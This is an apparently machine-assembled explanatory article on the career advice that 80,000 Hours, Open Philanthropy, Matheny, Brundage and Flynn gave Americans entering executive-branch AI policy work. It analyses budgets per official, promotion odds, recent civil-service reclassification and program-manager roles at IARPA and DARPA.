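# National-security and executive-branch careers in AI policy: the advice given before 2022

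## Who gave the advice and how the executive branch is staffed

Between 2017 and 2021, a small circle of career advisers and grantmakers urged Americans worried about advanced AI to work in the executive branch, the part of the US federal government under the president. They meant the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House and the agencies that fund scientific research. Most of the circle came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. The movement's best-known source of career advice is the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The circle also included Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that counted AI among its priorities and in 2021 set up its own fellowship for people who wanted to try policy work.

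The advisers' interest in government began with a worry that AI developers would race each other. In 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), Niel Bowerman argued that competing developers would have a reason to skimp on safety, and that governments could either feed such a race or prevent it. The US government can also do things that no company can, such as tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make firms put government contracts first. In a talk to effective altruists, Jason Matheny (2017) pointed to decisions that only governments make, such as whether to go to war and which weapons to field. He was then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies.

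Such questions matter to someone choosing a career because, according to the revised 80,000 Hours article, elected politicians don't settle them alone. The article describes politicians as generalists who rely on specialists inside government for their priorities as well as for carrying them out. Few specialists were thinking about advanced AI. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage (2017) estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. He wanted people to start early because solutions could take a long time to put in place, fewer interests were entrenched, and nobody could say when particular capabilities would arrive. In a passage of the 2019 article that the philanthropy website Giving Compass reprinted, Bowerman reported seeing no evidence of "much engagement on more speculative, long-term risks by governments".

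The weakest part of the argument is the inference that officials who care about AI will make better decisions about it. 80,000 Hours conceded that it did not know how much concern for AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than any other talented official.

### White House offices, departments and agencies

The offices closest to the president are small, and their staff mostly advise and coordinate. National Security Council (NSC) staff prepare decisions on foreign and defense policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) helps set the budget that the White House requests from Congress. The departments, including Defense, State, Commerce and Energy, have the large workforces and budgets. Most of the relevant agencies belong to a department,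 but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is independent. The advisers also recommended jobs in Congress, a separate branch that passes laws and approves spending.

The decisions an official can make depend a good deal on whether the office sets policy, funds research or carries out orders. Among policy offices, Brundage singled out the NSC and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which he expected to influence rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had a looser brief, and its staff studied security problems that might be decades away. Matheny considered it one of the most important organizations in government.

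In Matheny's account, OMB helps set the budget request for research, the appropriations committees in Congress approve it, and the funding agencies choose how to spend the money. Those agencies include NSF, IARPA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which served as IARPA's model. At IARPA and DARPA, program managers make most of these decisions. They serve fixed terms, design research programs and choose whom to fund.

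Other offices mainly carry out policy. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency works against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) cites this as an example of formal power. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to oversee and standardize AI work across the armed services and defense agencies.

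The government's own AI research was organized along the same division. According to the US Department of Energy's slides, *Overview of the American AI Initiative* (2019), a Select Committee of the most senior research leaders advises the White House on priorities. A subcommittee of officials who control AI research budgets carries out the committee's plans, and AI experts from across the agencies meet in a working group. A newly recruited specialist would most likely have joined the experts and relied on others to reach the White House and release money.

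### Career staff, senior executives and political appointees

Most federal employees are career staff, who keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. 80,000 Hours puts the workforce at about 2.3 million people, excluding the Postal Service, with about 370,000 of them in Washington. The Senior Executive Service (SES) sits above the ordinary grades and consists of roughly 7,000 managers who link the permanent workforce to the political leadership. Most of them rose through government, although political appointees may hold up to a tenth of SES posts. The president, the vice president and agency heads also choose about 4,000 political appointees, who usually leave when the administration changes.

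Reaching the Senior Executive Service (SES) normally takes years in the bureaucracy. Political appointees come from industry, universities, think tanks and the retired military as well as the civil service, so a person can build a reputation outside government and enter near the top. 80,000 Hours thought appointees were likely to have the most influence over AI policy, and that SES jobs were also influential and a useful step toward an appointment.

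Serving as a political appointee in one party's administration can make it harder to work for the other's. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a more recent page, warns more broadly that past ties to a party, including donations, may shut a person out of appointed posts while the other party holds the presidency. Career civil servants can stay out of party politics, at least until someone offers them one of the most senior jobs.

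Many people in these offices fit none of the categories. Program managers usually serve no more than five years. Matheny said that most people working at IARPA in 2017 were contractors, because the agency needed more kinds of expertise than it could hire directly and often needed them only for short periods. Fellows spend a year or two in a government office, often funded by an outside organization. Matheny centered his advice on this kind of short-term service. He told his audience that two or five years in government could do a great deal of good, and he recommended moving between government, industry, universities and nonprofits throughout a career.

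### What each adviser recommended

Matheny, who spoke on 3 June 2017, was the most confident of the advisers and the only one then holding a US government post. He said effective altruists were "nowhere near the saturation point" in government and that agencies had trouble recruiting even for fairly junior jobs with a high potential impact. But he was speaking as a recruiter, and he ended by asking listeners to contact him because he needed the help. He listed many offices outside AI because he was also talking about engineered viruses, nuclear war, global health and animal welfare.

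Brundage's guide came out within days of the talk and was far more tentative. Brundage was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and, as he mentions in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (2024), has also worked at the US Department of Energy. For research on long-term AI policy, he wrote, it was "not clear where in government would be the best place". The best place to put policies into practice was also unclear, because it depended on policies nobody had yet developed. He advised readers to build career capital (the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later jobs easier to get), aim for the most influential relevant post, and move when a changing political climate favored a different agency. He expected years to pass before practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical. He also warned that careless advocates could do harm, for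 instance by making an arms race more likely if they promoted AI as a source of strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation. Eight years later, in *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours still found it hard to predict when and where the key decisions would be made.

Carrick Flynn, a colleague of Brundage's at Oxford, posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on 27 September (Flynn, 2017). He argued that researchers first had to answer basic questions, such as whether a national AI laboratory would help or hurt and whether intellectual-property law should be tighter or looser. Until then, most work on putting policy into practice would have to wait. Flynn trusted only three or four recommendations to governments, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races. He advised most people who wanted to help to gain positions of influence in the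 meantime, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act at short notice, but he did not name a specific office.

Read literally, the advice asked people to spend years working toward positions before anyone could tell them what to do there. The defense is that advancement is slow, so people who wait to learn what to do may reach those positions too late to do it. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

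On 31 January 2019, 80,000 Hours published an article by Bowerman, its in-house specialist on AI policy careers. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said the article was based on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several people who had advised government from universities and nonprofits. Bowerman had also spoken to research scientists and to experts at foundations and nonprofits. On this basis, 80,000 Hours saw room for "hundreds of people" to build expertise, but it called the path high-risk and high-reward and said it might lead to little social impact.

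That is weak evidence for advising hundreds of people on their careers. The announcement does not mention any group of people who had tried government and given up, and officials have some reason to rate their own influence highly. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could give an example of having done a lot of good, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the revised text that it could not check the stories.

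In 2021 Open Philanthropy went from giving career advice to funding people. By early August it was taking applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship, which would help people find places in executive-branch offices, Congress or think tanks. In answers to questions about the program, it said it had chosen the United States because the US government was especially important to its priorities. It was mainly looking for people with US citizenship or a plausible path to it, since many of the most influential posts require it. Open Philanthropy was confident that US policy would shape AI, but less confident about individual applicants. It expected some fellows to find that government did not suit them, and thought they could still take what they had learned to technology firms or effective altruist organizations.

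The last of the texts is 80,000 Hours' general career review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, which Benjamin Todd (2021) posted on 9 November. Based on a "medium-depth investigation", it holds that the path may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. It says that research jobs were scarce but policy positions could absorb hundreds of people. The review advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people, and not to push for a specific proposal. Flynn had also advised patience, but by then he no longer endorsed that advice.

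These opinions were not independent. Brundage thanked both Flynn and Bowerman for comments on his guide. Bowerman in turn thanked Brundage, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who was the program officer for Open Philanthropy's fellowship. 80,000 Hours discloses that Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. Agreement among them about an office is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. OSTP is the only office that all of them except Flynn named.

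| Date | Source | Executive-branch offices named |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2017 | Matheny | For catastrophic risks: NSC, OSTP, Office of Net Assessment, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Strategic Command, Federal Emergency Management Agency, the biodefense agency BARDA, CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency. For research money: OMB, National Institutes of Health, NSF, IARPA, DARPA and their counterparts for homeland security and energy |
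| June 2017 | Brundage | For research: IARPA, DARPA, Office of Net Assessment, OSTP, NSF, Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, Office of Naval Research, US Digital Service. For practice: NSC, OSTP, Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, Department of Labor, Domestic Policy Council |
| 27 September 2017 | Flynn | None |
| January 2019, in the July 2023 revision | 80,000 Hours | OMB, NSC, OSTP; four State Department offices; in Defense, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, DARPA and Defense Technology Security Administration; IARPA and the National Security Agency; in Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, National Institute of Standards and Technology and CHIPS office; two Energy offices; two NSF directorates; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
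| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | OSTP; unspecified offices in Defense and NSF |
| November–December 2021 | Todd | OSTP, NSC, Office of the Secretary of Defense, "Joint AI Research Center", DARPA, IARPA |

### Later changes to the texts

80,000 Hours has revised the most detailed of these texts, and its website now has the July 2023 version. The opening and summary of the January 2019 version are still on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Giving Compass reprinted a few more paragraphs. The long list of offices and the figure of 7,000 SES posts can be traced only to the 2023 revision. Parts of the list cannot be older than 2022, when the Pentagon merged the JAIC into the CDAO and Congress passed the CHIPS Act, the semiconductor law behind the Commerce Department's CHIPS office.

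The article's estimate of how much money officials oversee mixes old and new figures. 80,000 Hours still introduces it with a discretionary federal budget of $1.2 trillion, but adds in a footnote that the total had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, "since this article was first published". The results in the table match only the larger budget. Dividing $1.7 trillion among 4,000 political appointees gives the listed $425 million each, while $1.2 trillion would give $300 million.

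Where both wordings are available, the revised one is mostly more cautious. In 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was "a chance" the career would have little social impact. In 2023 this became "a significant chance", and the claim that there was room for hundreds of people became "potentially room". The revision also omits Bowerman's remark about governments' lack of engagement with long-term risks.

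Brundage's guide has changed less visibly. Its reading list now includes an item from 2022, but a remark that OpenAI "didn't exist two years ago" dates at least that part of the text to 2017.

The career review instead misnames an office. Its "Joint AI Research Center" is almost certainly the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), whose director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, appears in the record of a March 2019 US Senate hearing, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019). Todd posted the review in November 2021, but the text refers to hiring "as of December 2021", so someone updated it afterward without correcting the name. The JAIC was about to lose its independence. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced a new Chief Digital and AI Officer and a reorganization of the JAIC, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging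 Technology (CSET).

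## How much influence an official has and how long it takes to gain

80,000 Hours backed its advice with estimates of how much public money officials influence and how likely an entrant is to reach a senior post. Matheny did a similar calculation for a single budget decision. The figures are rough, and some contain mistakes. They matter because anyone who followed the advice accepted a slow rise to seniority, and a high chance of achieving little, in return for a small chance of great influence. The corrected figures still support going into government, but much less strongly.

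### Budgets per official

80,000 Hours estimated influence over spending by dividing the discretionary budget (which excludes standing commitments such as Social Security and Medicare) by the number of people at each level of government. The last column below shows the same calculation with the $1.2 trillion budget given in the article's main text.

| Group | Approximate number | 80,000 Hours' figure per person per year | With a $1.2 trillion budget |
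|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except the Postal Service | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service (SES) and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The published figures rest on the 2022 budget of $1.7 trillion, which makes them about 40% higher than those in the last column.

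Each row also divides up the same money. 80,000 Hours acknowledges "substantial double-counting", since an appointee, a senior executive and an ordinary employee can't all have complete control of one budget. It treats the results as upper bounds on each group's average influence, and guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. The average for appointees as a group can't be too low, because the 4,000 appointees would average exactly $425 million each if they controlled every discretionary dollar and nobody else had a say. Only individuals near the top, such as a cabinet secretary, could exceed that.

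Congress limits all of these officials, because it approves the spending. Only a small part of the money concerns AI. In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours gives three examples of federal spending related to AI in 2024: $11 billion on autonomous military applications, $1 billion on supercomputing and $69 million on national research institutes. These aren't a full count, but they add up to about 0.7% of $1.7 trillion, or $1 million for each of 12,000 senior officials. Few of those officials deal with AI, and the ones who do may oversee far more, so an average over the whole government is a poor guide to what an AI specialist would control.

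Budgets are a poor measure of some kinds of influence. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an agreement to avoid a race between AI developers, which would cost the government very little to negotiate. More direct evidence comes from the officials it interviewed, some of whom described starting programs worth tens of millions of dollars, saving Americans hundreds of millions, or moving billions to a potentially better use. If those unchecked accounts are right, some mid-level staff can influence sums as large as those in the table.

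80,000 Hours also compared government work with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. It argued that fewer people compete for influence over a budget they can't spend on themselves than for a higher salary. A government job should therefore bring influence over more dollars than an equally competitive job in business, even after discounting for the restrictions on public money. This is plausible for much of the bureaucracy but less so for the White House, where jobs are among the hardest to get, according to 80,000 Hours' more recent page on government careers.

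### The chance of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours estimated the chance of promotion into the Senior Executive Service (SES) using what it called a very simplistic model, which assumed that only employees in Washington can move up. It concluded that the average employee there would spend 6% of a career in the SES, and inferred that the chance of getting in must be higher than 6%.

That inference is sound, because people spend only part of their careers in the Senior Executive Service (SES). Suppose 100 people work for 30 years each and together spend 6% of that time, or 180 years, in the SES. If every member stayed for all 30 years, only six could serve. If members stay for ten years on average, 18 of the 100 get in, and if they stay for five years, 36 do. In general, the chance of promotion is the senior share of all posts, multiplied by the average length of a federal career and divided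 by the average time spent in a senior post.

The 6% figure looks wrong. 80,000 Hours doesn't show how it reached it, and its own table gives 12,000 senior posts and a Washington workforce of 370,000, which works out to 3.2%. Reaching 6% would require about 22,000 senior posts or a workforce of only 200,000.

Even 3.2% is too high, because the 12,000 includes political appointees, most of whom never join the SES. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, counted 7,095 career and 650 non-career members of the SES in fiscal 2018. Its *SES Member Profile* reported that 75% of members worked in the Washington area as of June 2010. If that share still holds, the area has about 5,300 career posts for 370,000 people, a ratio of 1.4%.

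The chance of promotion under each assumption, for a 30-year career, is as follows.

| Average time in a senior post | If 6% of posts are senior | If 3.2% are (SES and appointees) | If 1.4% are (career SES in Washington) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 15 years | 12% | 6% | 3% |

Many people leave government long before 30 years. If the average stay were 15 years, every percentage in the table would halve.

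These averages, however, cover everyone who works in Washington, including people with no interest in management. 80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better, especially graduates of top law and policy schools. It had no data on this and relied on common opinion in Washington. One person said that officials who meet a Yale Law graduate sometimes joke awkwardly that the graduate will probably be their boss one day. 80,000 Hours also cited its earlier estimate that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools who ran for Congress would have between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat. That estimate is about elections and is only loosely relevant to promotion. Still, a strong candidate could plausibly have two or three times the average chance, which would raise 4% to roughly 10%.

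80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that very few political appointments are relevant to AI, and the same is presumably true of Senior Executive Service (SES) positions.

### Twenty senior posts and 200 entrants

80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least 20 senior offices to be involved. It assumed that each entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, so it estimated that 200 people would need to enter the field.

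That calculation gives 20 people who hold a senior post at some time in their careers, but the stated aim was to have 20 of them in government when decisions arise. If each spends ten years of a 30-year career in a senior post, and the 200 entrants are at different stages of their careers, only about seven will be in post at any one time. Having 20 at once would take 600 entrants, or about 1,400 with the 4% chance from the table. Some would also end up in the wrong offices, so the number needed would be even higher.

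Specialists can seek jobs in the offices that matter, and they may do some good before they become senior, so the number needed could be lower. 80,000 Hours also concedes that its estimate leaves out what these people could achieve elsewhere, and that each additional specialist adds less than the one before. The estimate gives some support to the idea that government could use hundreds of people who understand AI, but it can't establish that the two-hundredth would do more good there than in another job.

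### A 10% chance of affecting $10 billion

Matheny said in 2017 that fairly junior staff at OMB, the White House budget office, influence multibillion-dollar decisions. Even a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision, he said, "means a billion dollars in expectation".

The billion dollars is the amount of money affected. The good the official does is that amount multiplied by the improvement in how it is spent. If the better choice makes the money 5% more useful, the expected gain is 10% × $10 billion × 5%, or $50 million. With a 1% improvement, it is $10 million. The gain reaches $1 billion only if the official's advice turns entirely wasted spending into entirely useful spending.

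The $50 million estimate shrinks further because somebody else would otherwise have held the job. If that person would have secured half the improvement, the estimate falls to $25 million. Officials can also make a decision worse. Suppose the 10% chance of affecting the outcome consists of a 6% chance of improving it by 5% and a 4% chance of worsening it by 5%. The expected gain then falls from $50 million to $10 million, before allowing for a replacement.

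In another example, Matheny did discount government spending. He said that agency directors can steer hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that this would be valuable even if government money did only 10% as much good as money given outside a bureaucracy. Again, a director's impact depends on how much better they do than their replacement would have. If a director spends $500 million at 10% effectiveness and a replacement would have managed 8%, the director has added the equivalent of $10 million given outside a bureaucracy.

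Matheny's $1 billion may be too high by a factor of 20 to 100. The remaining $10 million to $50 million is still more than most people could donate from a lifetime's salary, and a budget official may work on several such decisions. The advice to consider government therefore still holds, but it now depends heavily on whether the official would choose better than whoever would otherwise have the job, which 80,000 Hours admitted it did not know.

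### Time on the ladder

Most white-collar federal jobs belong to the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Employees in ordinary career posts at grade 5 or above must currently serve 52 weeks in one grade before they qualify for the next, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026). Climbing one grade at a time from grade 9 to grade 15 therefore takes at least six years. In May 2026 the agency proposed abolishing the requirement, which dates from 1950. The law behind it expired in 1978, according to Government Executive's *OPM moves to allow agencies to promote workers faster* (2026).

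Abolishing the rule might not help much, because most careers move far more slowly than it allows. In the Office of Personnel Management's *The Fact Book* (1997), the average member of the Senior Executive Service (SES) in 1996 was 51.9 years old and had 22.8 years of service. Those years include time already spent in the SES, so the wait for promotion was shorter, but for many people it must still have been well over a decade. Senior executives do not appear to have become younger since then, and their average age was 53 in 2010. Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015) reported that only about 4% were under 40, and that most of those were political appointees and other non-career staff. An aging SES could bring a wave of retirements and faster promotion for the people below.

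80,000 Hours heard conflicting accounts of how fast a talented person could rise. Some people who knew government careers expected ambitious entrants to reach influential posts much sooner than usual. Others thought advancement was slower than in industry because government rewarded merit less. People trying to rise quickly often work up to 80 hours a week, for much less pay than companies offer.

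80,000 Hours expected people working their way up to senior government positions to spend most of their time on subjects other than AI, because senior officials need to know about a range of issues. They would learn how to draft policy and get things done in a large bureaucracy, but some of what they learned would be useless outside government.

Political appointees can skip most of the career ladder, but they risk losing their posts if their party loses the presidency. White House appointments also often end well before the administration does, according to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide. The presidency changed parties twice between January 2019, when the original article was published, and the end of 2026, so nobody tied to one party could have served as an appointee throughout. Appointees often spend the years out of power at think tanks or contractors and return in more senior roles,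 but the important decisions may come while they are away. Career staff stay on when the presidency changes parties, but they may have to carry out policies they oppose.

80,000 Hours concluded that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact. To have a large impact, an official has to be in the right place at the right time and have the judgment to act well. AI must also have major effects, and its development must include moments when a decision has lasting consequences. Coordinating rival developers must be possible, but not so easy that it would happen without intervention. 80,000 Hours didn't attach probabilities to these conditions. If there were five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommended the career because it thought the impact in those rare cases could be enormous.

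### Ways around the ladder

Matheny's alternative to the slow climb was a stint of two or five years. These stints suit jobs that carry authority from the start, such as managing a research program, but work less well for someone hoping to influence one major decision. If that decision is equally likely to come at any time within a decade, someone who serves for two years has a 20% chance of being there for it, and someone who serves for five has a 50% chance.

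Entering government from outside at a senior level is another shortcut, and the few SES members under 40 suggest that it works for some people. 80,000 Hours calls the route through academia or a think tank into an appointed post extremely competitive. Credentials help, and according to the November 2025 guide, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees.

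Experts can also have influence without taking a government post. The guide gives the example of COVID-19, when officials suddenly turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. Such experts need a reputation before the crisis. 80,000 Hours similarly advised those inside government to become people whose opinions others seek, so that they would have a say whichever office ended up in charge of AI.

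Several people with government experience recommended finding an official who is advancing quickly and has a decent chance of becoming the most senior person in the field, then winning that official's trust and becoming indispensable. Officials who spoke to 80,000 Hours thought this could bring more influence sooner than almost any other route, if done well and with some luck in the choice of mentor. However, they had done well in government themselves, and people who had picked the wrong mentor were less likely to be interviewed. If the mentor is a political appointee, the protégé also shares the partisan risk.

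The most persuasive reply is based on what federal employees told 80,000 Hours. They said they were seldom responsible for remarkably good things and more often did good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. This gives officials more opportunities to have influence, because they can point out a flaw in someone else's proposal without having the power to launch a new one. Stopping a worthless $10 billion program and freeing the money for a good one would also come much closer to the 100% improvement that Matheny's figure requires. Such successes are hard to verify, though, since many bad proposals would have failed anyway.

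### A company job first

Although 80,000 Hours was enthusiastic about government work, it generally advised readers to take a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. It named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. It thought these companies would matter more to AI's development in the short run than the US government would, and that each senior employee was likely to have more influence because the companies had fewer of them. It also thought employees would learn more about AI and face less pressure to work on unimportant problems, and could probably move into government fairly easily later.

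This is hard to reconcile with the article's claim elsewhere that policy work inside key governments is more neglected than policy work at the top AI companies. Comparing staff numbers also leaves out the difference in powers. A senior company employee may influence one developer's decisions, while an official may help write rules that bind all developers. Company policy staff are also paid to represent their employer's interests.

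The recommendation is stronger as advice about the order of jobs. A few years at a company can give people technical knowledge that government lacks, and 80,000 Hours explicitly left open a later move into government if the government took a more active role. How easy that move is matters a lot, but 80,000 Hours offered only its expectation. Its more recent page makes company jobs less prominent and lists them with technical degrees, research, courses and fellowships as ways to establish expertise.

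### The ladder and current AI forecasts

A slow career looked more reasonable when advanced AI seemed far away. A footnote in the revised 80,000 Hours article still cites a median expert estimate that the full automation of human jobs would take 122 years. If that estimate were right, someone could spend 20 years reaching a senior post and still get there long before full automation.

Forecasts made in late 2026 are very different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by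 Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, anyone starting now has too little time to gain influence through ordinary promotion. Federal hiring can take months, and a clearance for a White House job can take more than a year, so a person who applied in December 2026 might still be waiting when AI began to replace leading researchers. Erdil's median forecast leaves about 14 years, which is enough to reach grade 15, and perhaps the SES for someone who rises quickly, but is less than a typical senior executive's length of service. People who took the advice in 2019 are better placed because they have had seven years to advance.

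Government decisions will still matter when AI reaches one of these milestones. Governments could themselves cause the slowdown that the AI Futures Project leaves out of its forecast. But the officials who make those decisions will mostly be people who are already in senior posts or can enter at that level. 80,000 Hours has adjusted its advice accordingly. It says readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should prefer short master's programs to law degrees and doctorates, and consider fellowships or jobs in Congress, where staff can advance faster.

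### Weaker job protection since 2025

Career officials gain influence slowly, but they used to have considerable job security because agencies found it hard to fire them. That began to change in October 2020, when President Trump created a job category called Schedule F for career staff who influence policy. President Biden abolished it in January 2021 before any posts had moved into it, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025). Trump restored it on the first day of his second term and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career.

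The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes the Office of Personnel Management's final rule, published in February 2026. The president decides which posts belong in the category, and agencies are still supposed to fill them on merit. Staff in these posts can't appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears such cases. They also can't take complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers to the Office of Special Counsel, an outside investigator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* explains that each agency must instead set up its own process.

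An order Trump issued on 3 June 2026 moved about 8,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*. The personnel office had first estimated 50,000. The posts include a biological science administrator at the National Science Foundation and, according to Wagner (2026) in *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*, jobs at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

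The order affects a small part of the workforce, but the posts it affects are the ones the career advice recommended aiming for. According to a White House official cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, almost all of them are at grade 15 or above. A new official may therefore have full job protection for years and lose it on reaching an influential post.

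In the White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump argues that elected presidents need to be able to remove officials who perform badly. He cites findings that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for serious underperformance. If those findings are right, the change might help a capable official who has to rely on a weak team. Unions and Democrats in Congress fear political firings. The personnel office replies that the rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination, but staff will find that ban harder to enforce without an outside appeal.

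The loss of job protection especially weakens the argument that officials can stop bad policies, because an official who objects to a harmful proposal now depends more on the goodwill of the people who want it. Career staff have taken on some of the insecurity of political appointees without gaining their authority.

The category may also grow. Heckman (2026), in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*, described an early search for more posts to convert. Wagner (2026), in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*, found that agencies were already advertising jobs that were in the category or planned for it. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reported that the administration has also hired appointees under another new category, Schedule G. More appointed posts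 make it easier to enter government from outside, but mainly for people acceptable to the president's party.

Departures have also changed the odds of promotion, though it is hard to say in which direction. Senior posts may be open to those who remain, or may have been eliminated. McKenzie cites an estimate from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, which put the loss at federal science agencies from September 2024 to February 2026 at almost 118,000 employees.

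Courts could still restore some of the protection. Three lawsuits against the new category were continuing in June 2026. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a separate case was also allowed to proceed. The administration had relied on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, and if courts accepted that argument broadly, it could apply to far more than the 8,000 posts. A future president could also revoke the June order, as Biden revoked Schedule F, but a later one could reinstate it. The Congressional Research Service notes that legislation would probably last longer.

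## Running research programs at IARPA and DARPA

Program managers at IARPA and DARPA have never had the job security that career officials are now losing, but they direct research money almost from the start, without waiting years for promotion. Matheny said in 2017 that a typical manager was in their 30s, with a graduate degree in science or engineering and a few years of laboratory experience. The agency gave that person several tens of millions of dollars to solve one technical problem.

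Matheny had taken this route himself. He worked on infectious diseases until 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch, and then moved to defenses against engineered viruses. He decided that others were better researchers and that he could do more by getting them money. In an interview recorded in 2018 and published as a podcast by IARPA (2024), he said the attraction was funding a hundred scientists and engineers who were smarter than he was.

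DARPA offers the same kind of job on a larger scale. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, managed DARPA programs from 2011 to 2014. In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), she put the agency's budget at about $3.5 billion a year and the number of managers at roughly 100, or about $35 million a year each. Unlike most of the senior officials in 80,000 Hours' averages, DARPA's managers choose how to spend the money, although their superiors must first approve each program.

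### From proposal to approval

People apply with an idea for a program. According to IARPA's *Become a Program Manager*, applicants send a letter of interest, a résumé and written answers to the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. In Fisher's version there are eight, paraphrased here:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
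3. What is new about the proposed approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much money will it take?
7. How much time will it take?
8. What midterm and final tests would show success?

IARPA's own list has no separate question about risk, but it includes one about how the results will reach their intended users.

In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview about his years at IARPA, Matheny said that an office director next reviews the idea, followed by several more rounds of review. He called the process a cross between defending a dissertation and pitching to a venture capitalist. At DARPA, Fisher had 30 minutes to present a program to the agency's leaders and another 30 to answer questions. Soon afterward, they would either approve it or send her back to rework it. New managers took one to six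 months to get a first program approved.

The agencies want problems that are hard but not hopeless, with a chance of success that Matheny put between 5% and 50%. Important, neglected problems that are easy to solve therefore tend to fail the review, which is awkward for effective altruists, who look for such problems. Matheny considered the rule a mistake, because the government should welcome low-risk, high-reward research.

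Matheny also noticed that none of the eight questions covers whether somebody else would do the work anyway. Fisher said DARPA managers also had to explain why DARPA should get involved, which is a similar question, but Matheny thought the agencies seldom looked closely at who else was funding a solution.

As director, he added questions about misuse. Managers had to estimate how long a rival country or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to say whether the United States would regret the work if someone stole it, whether foreign intelligence services might misread its purpose, and whether defenses could be developed first. He suggested assuming at least a 10% chance that a given classified technology will be stolen.

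### Competing teams and outside testers

Once the program is approved, the manager publishes a call for proposals, explains it to interested researchers at a "proposers' day" and picks the teams. At DARPA, a committee of expert government employees helps choose them. Several teams then work on the same problem in parallel, and the manager judges them all by the same measures.

IARPA's FELIX program, which looked for signs of genetic engineering in organisms, shows how specific these measures can be. According to Berkeley Lab's *Researchers Aid in Quest to Identify Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2023), a test was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of natural organisms and miss at most 10% of modified ones. Four techniques reached the final phase.

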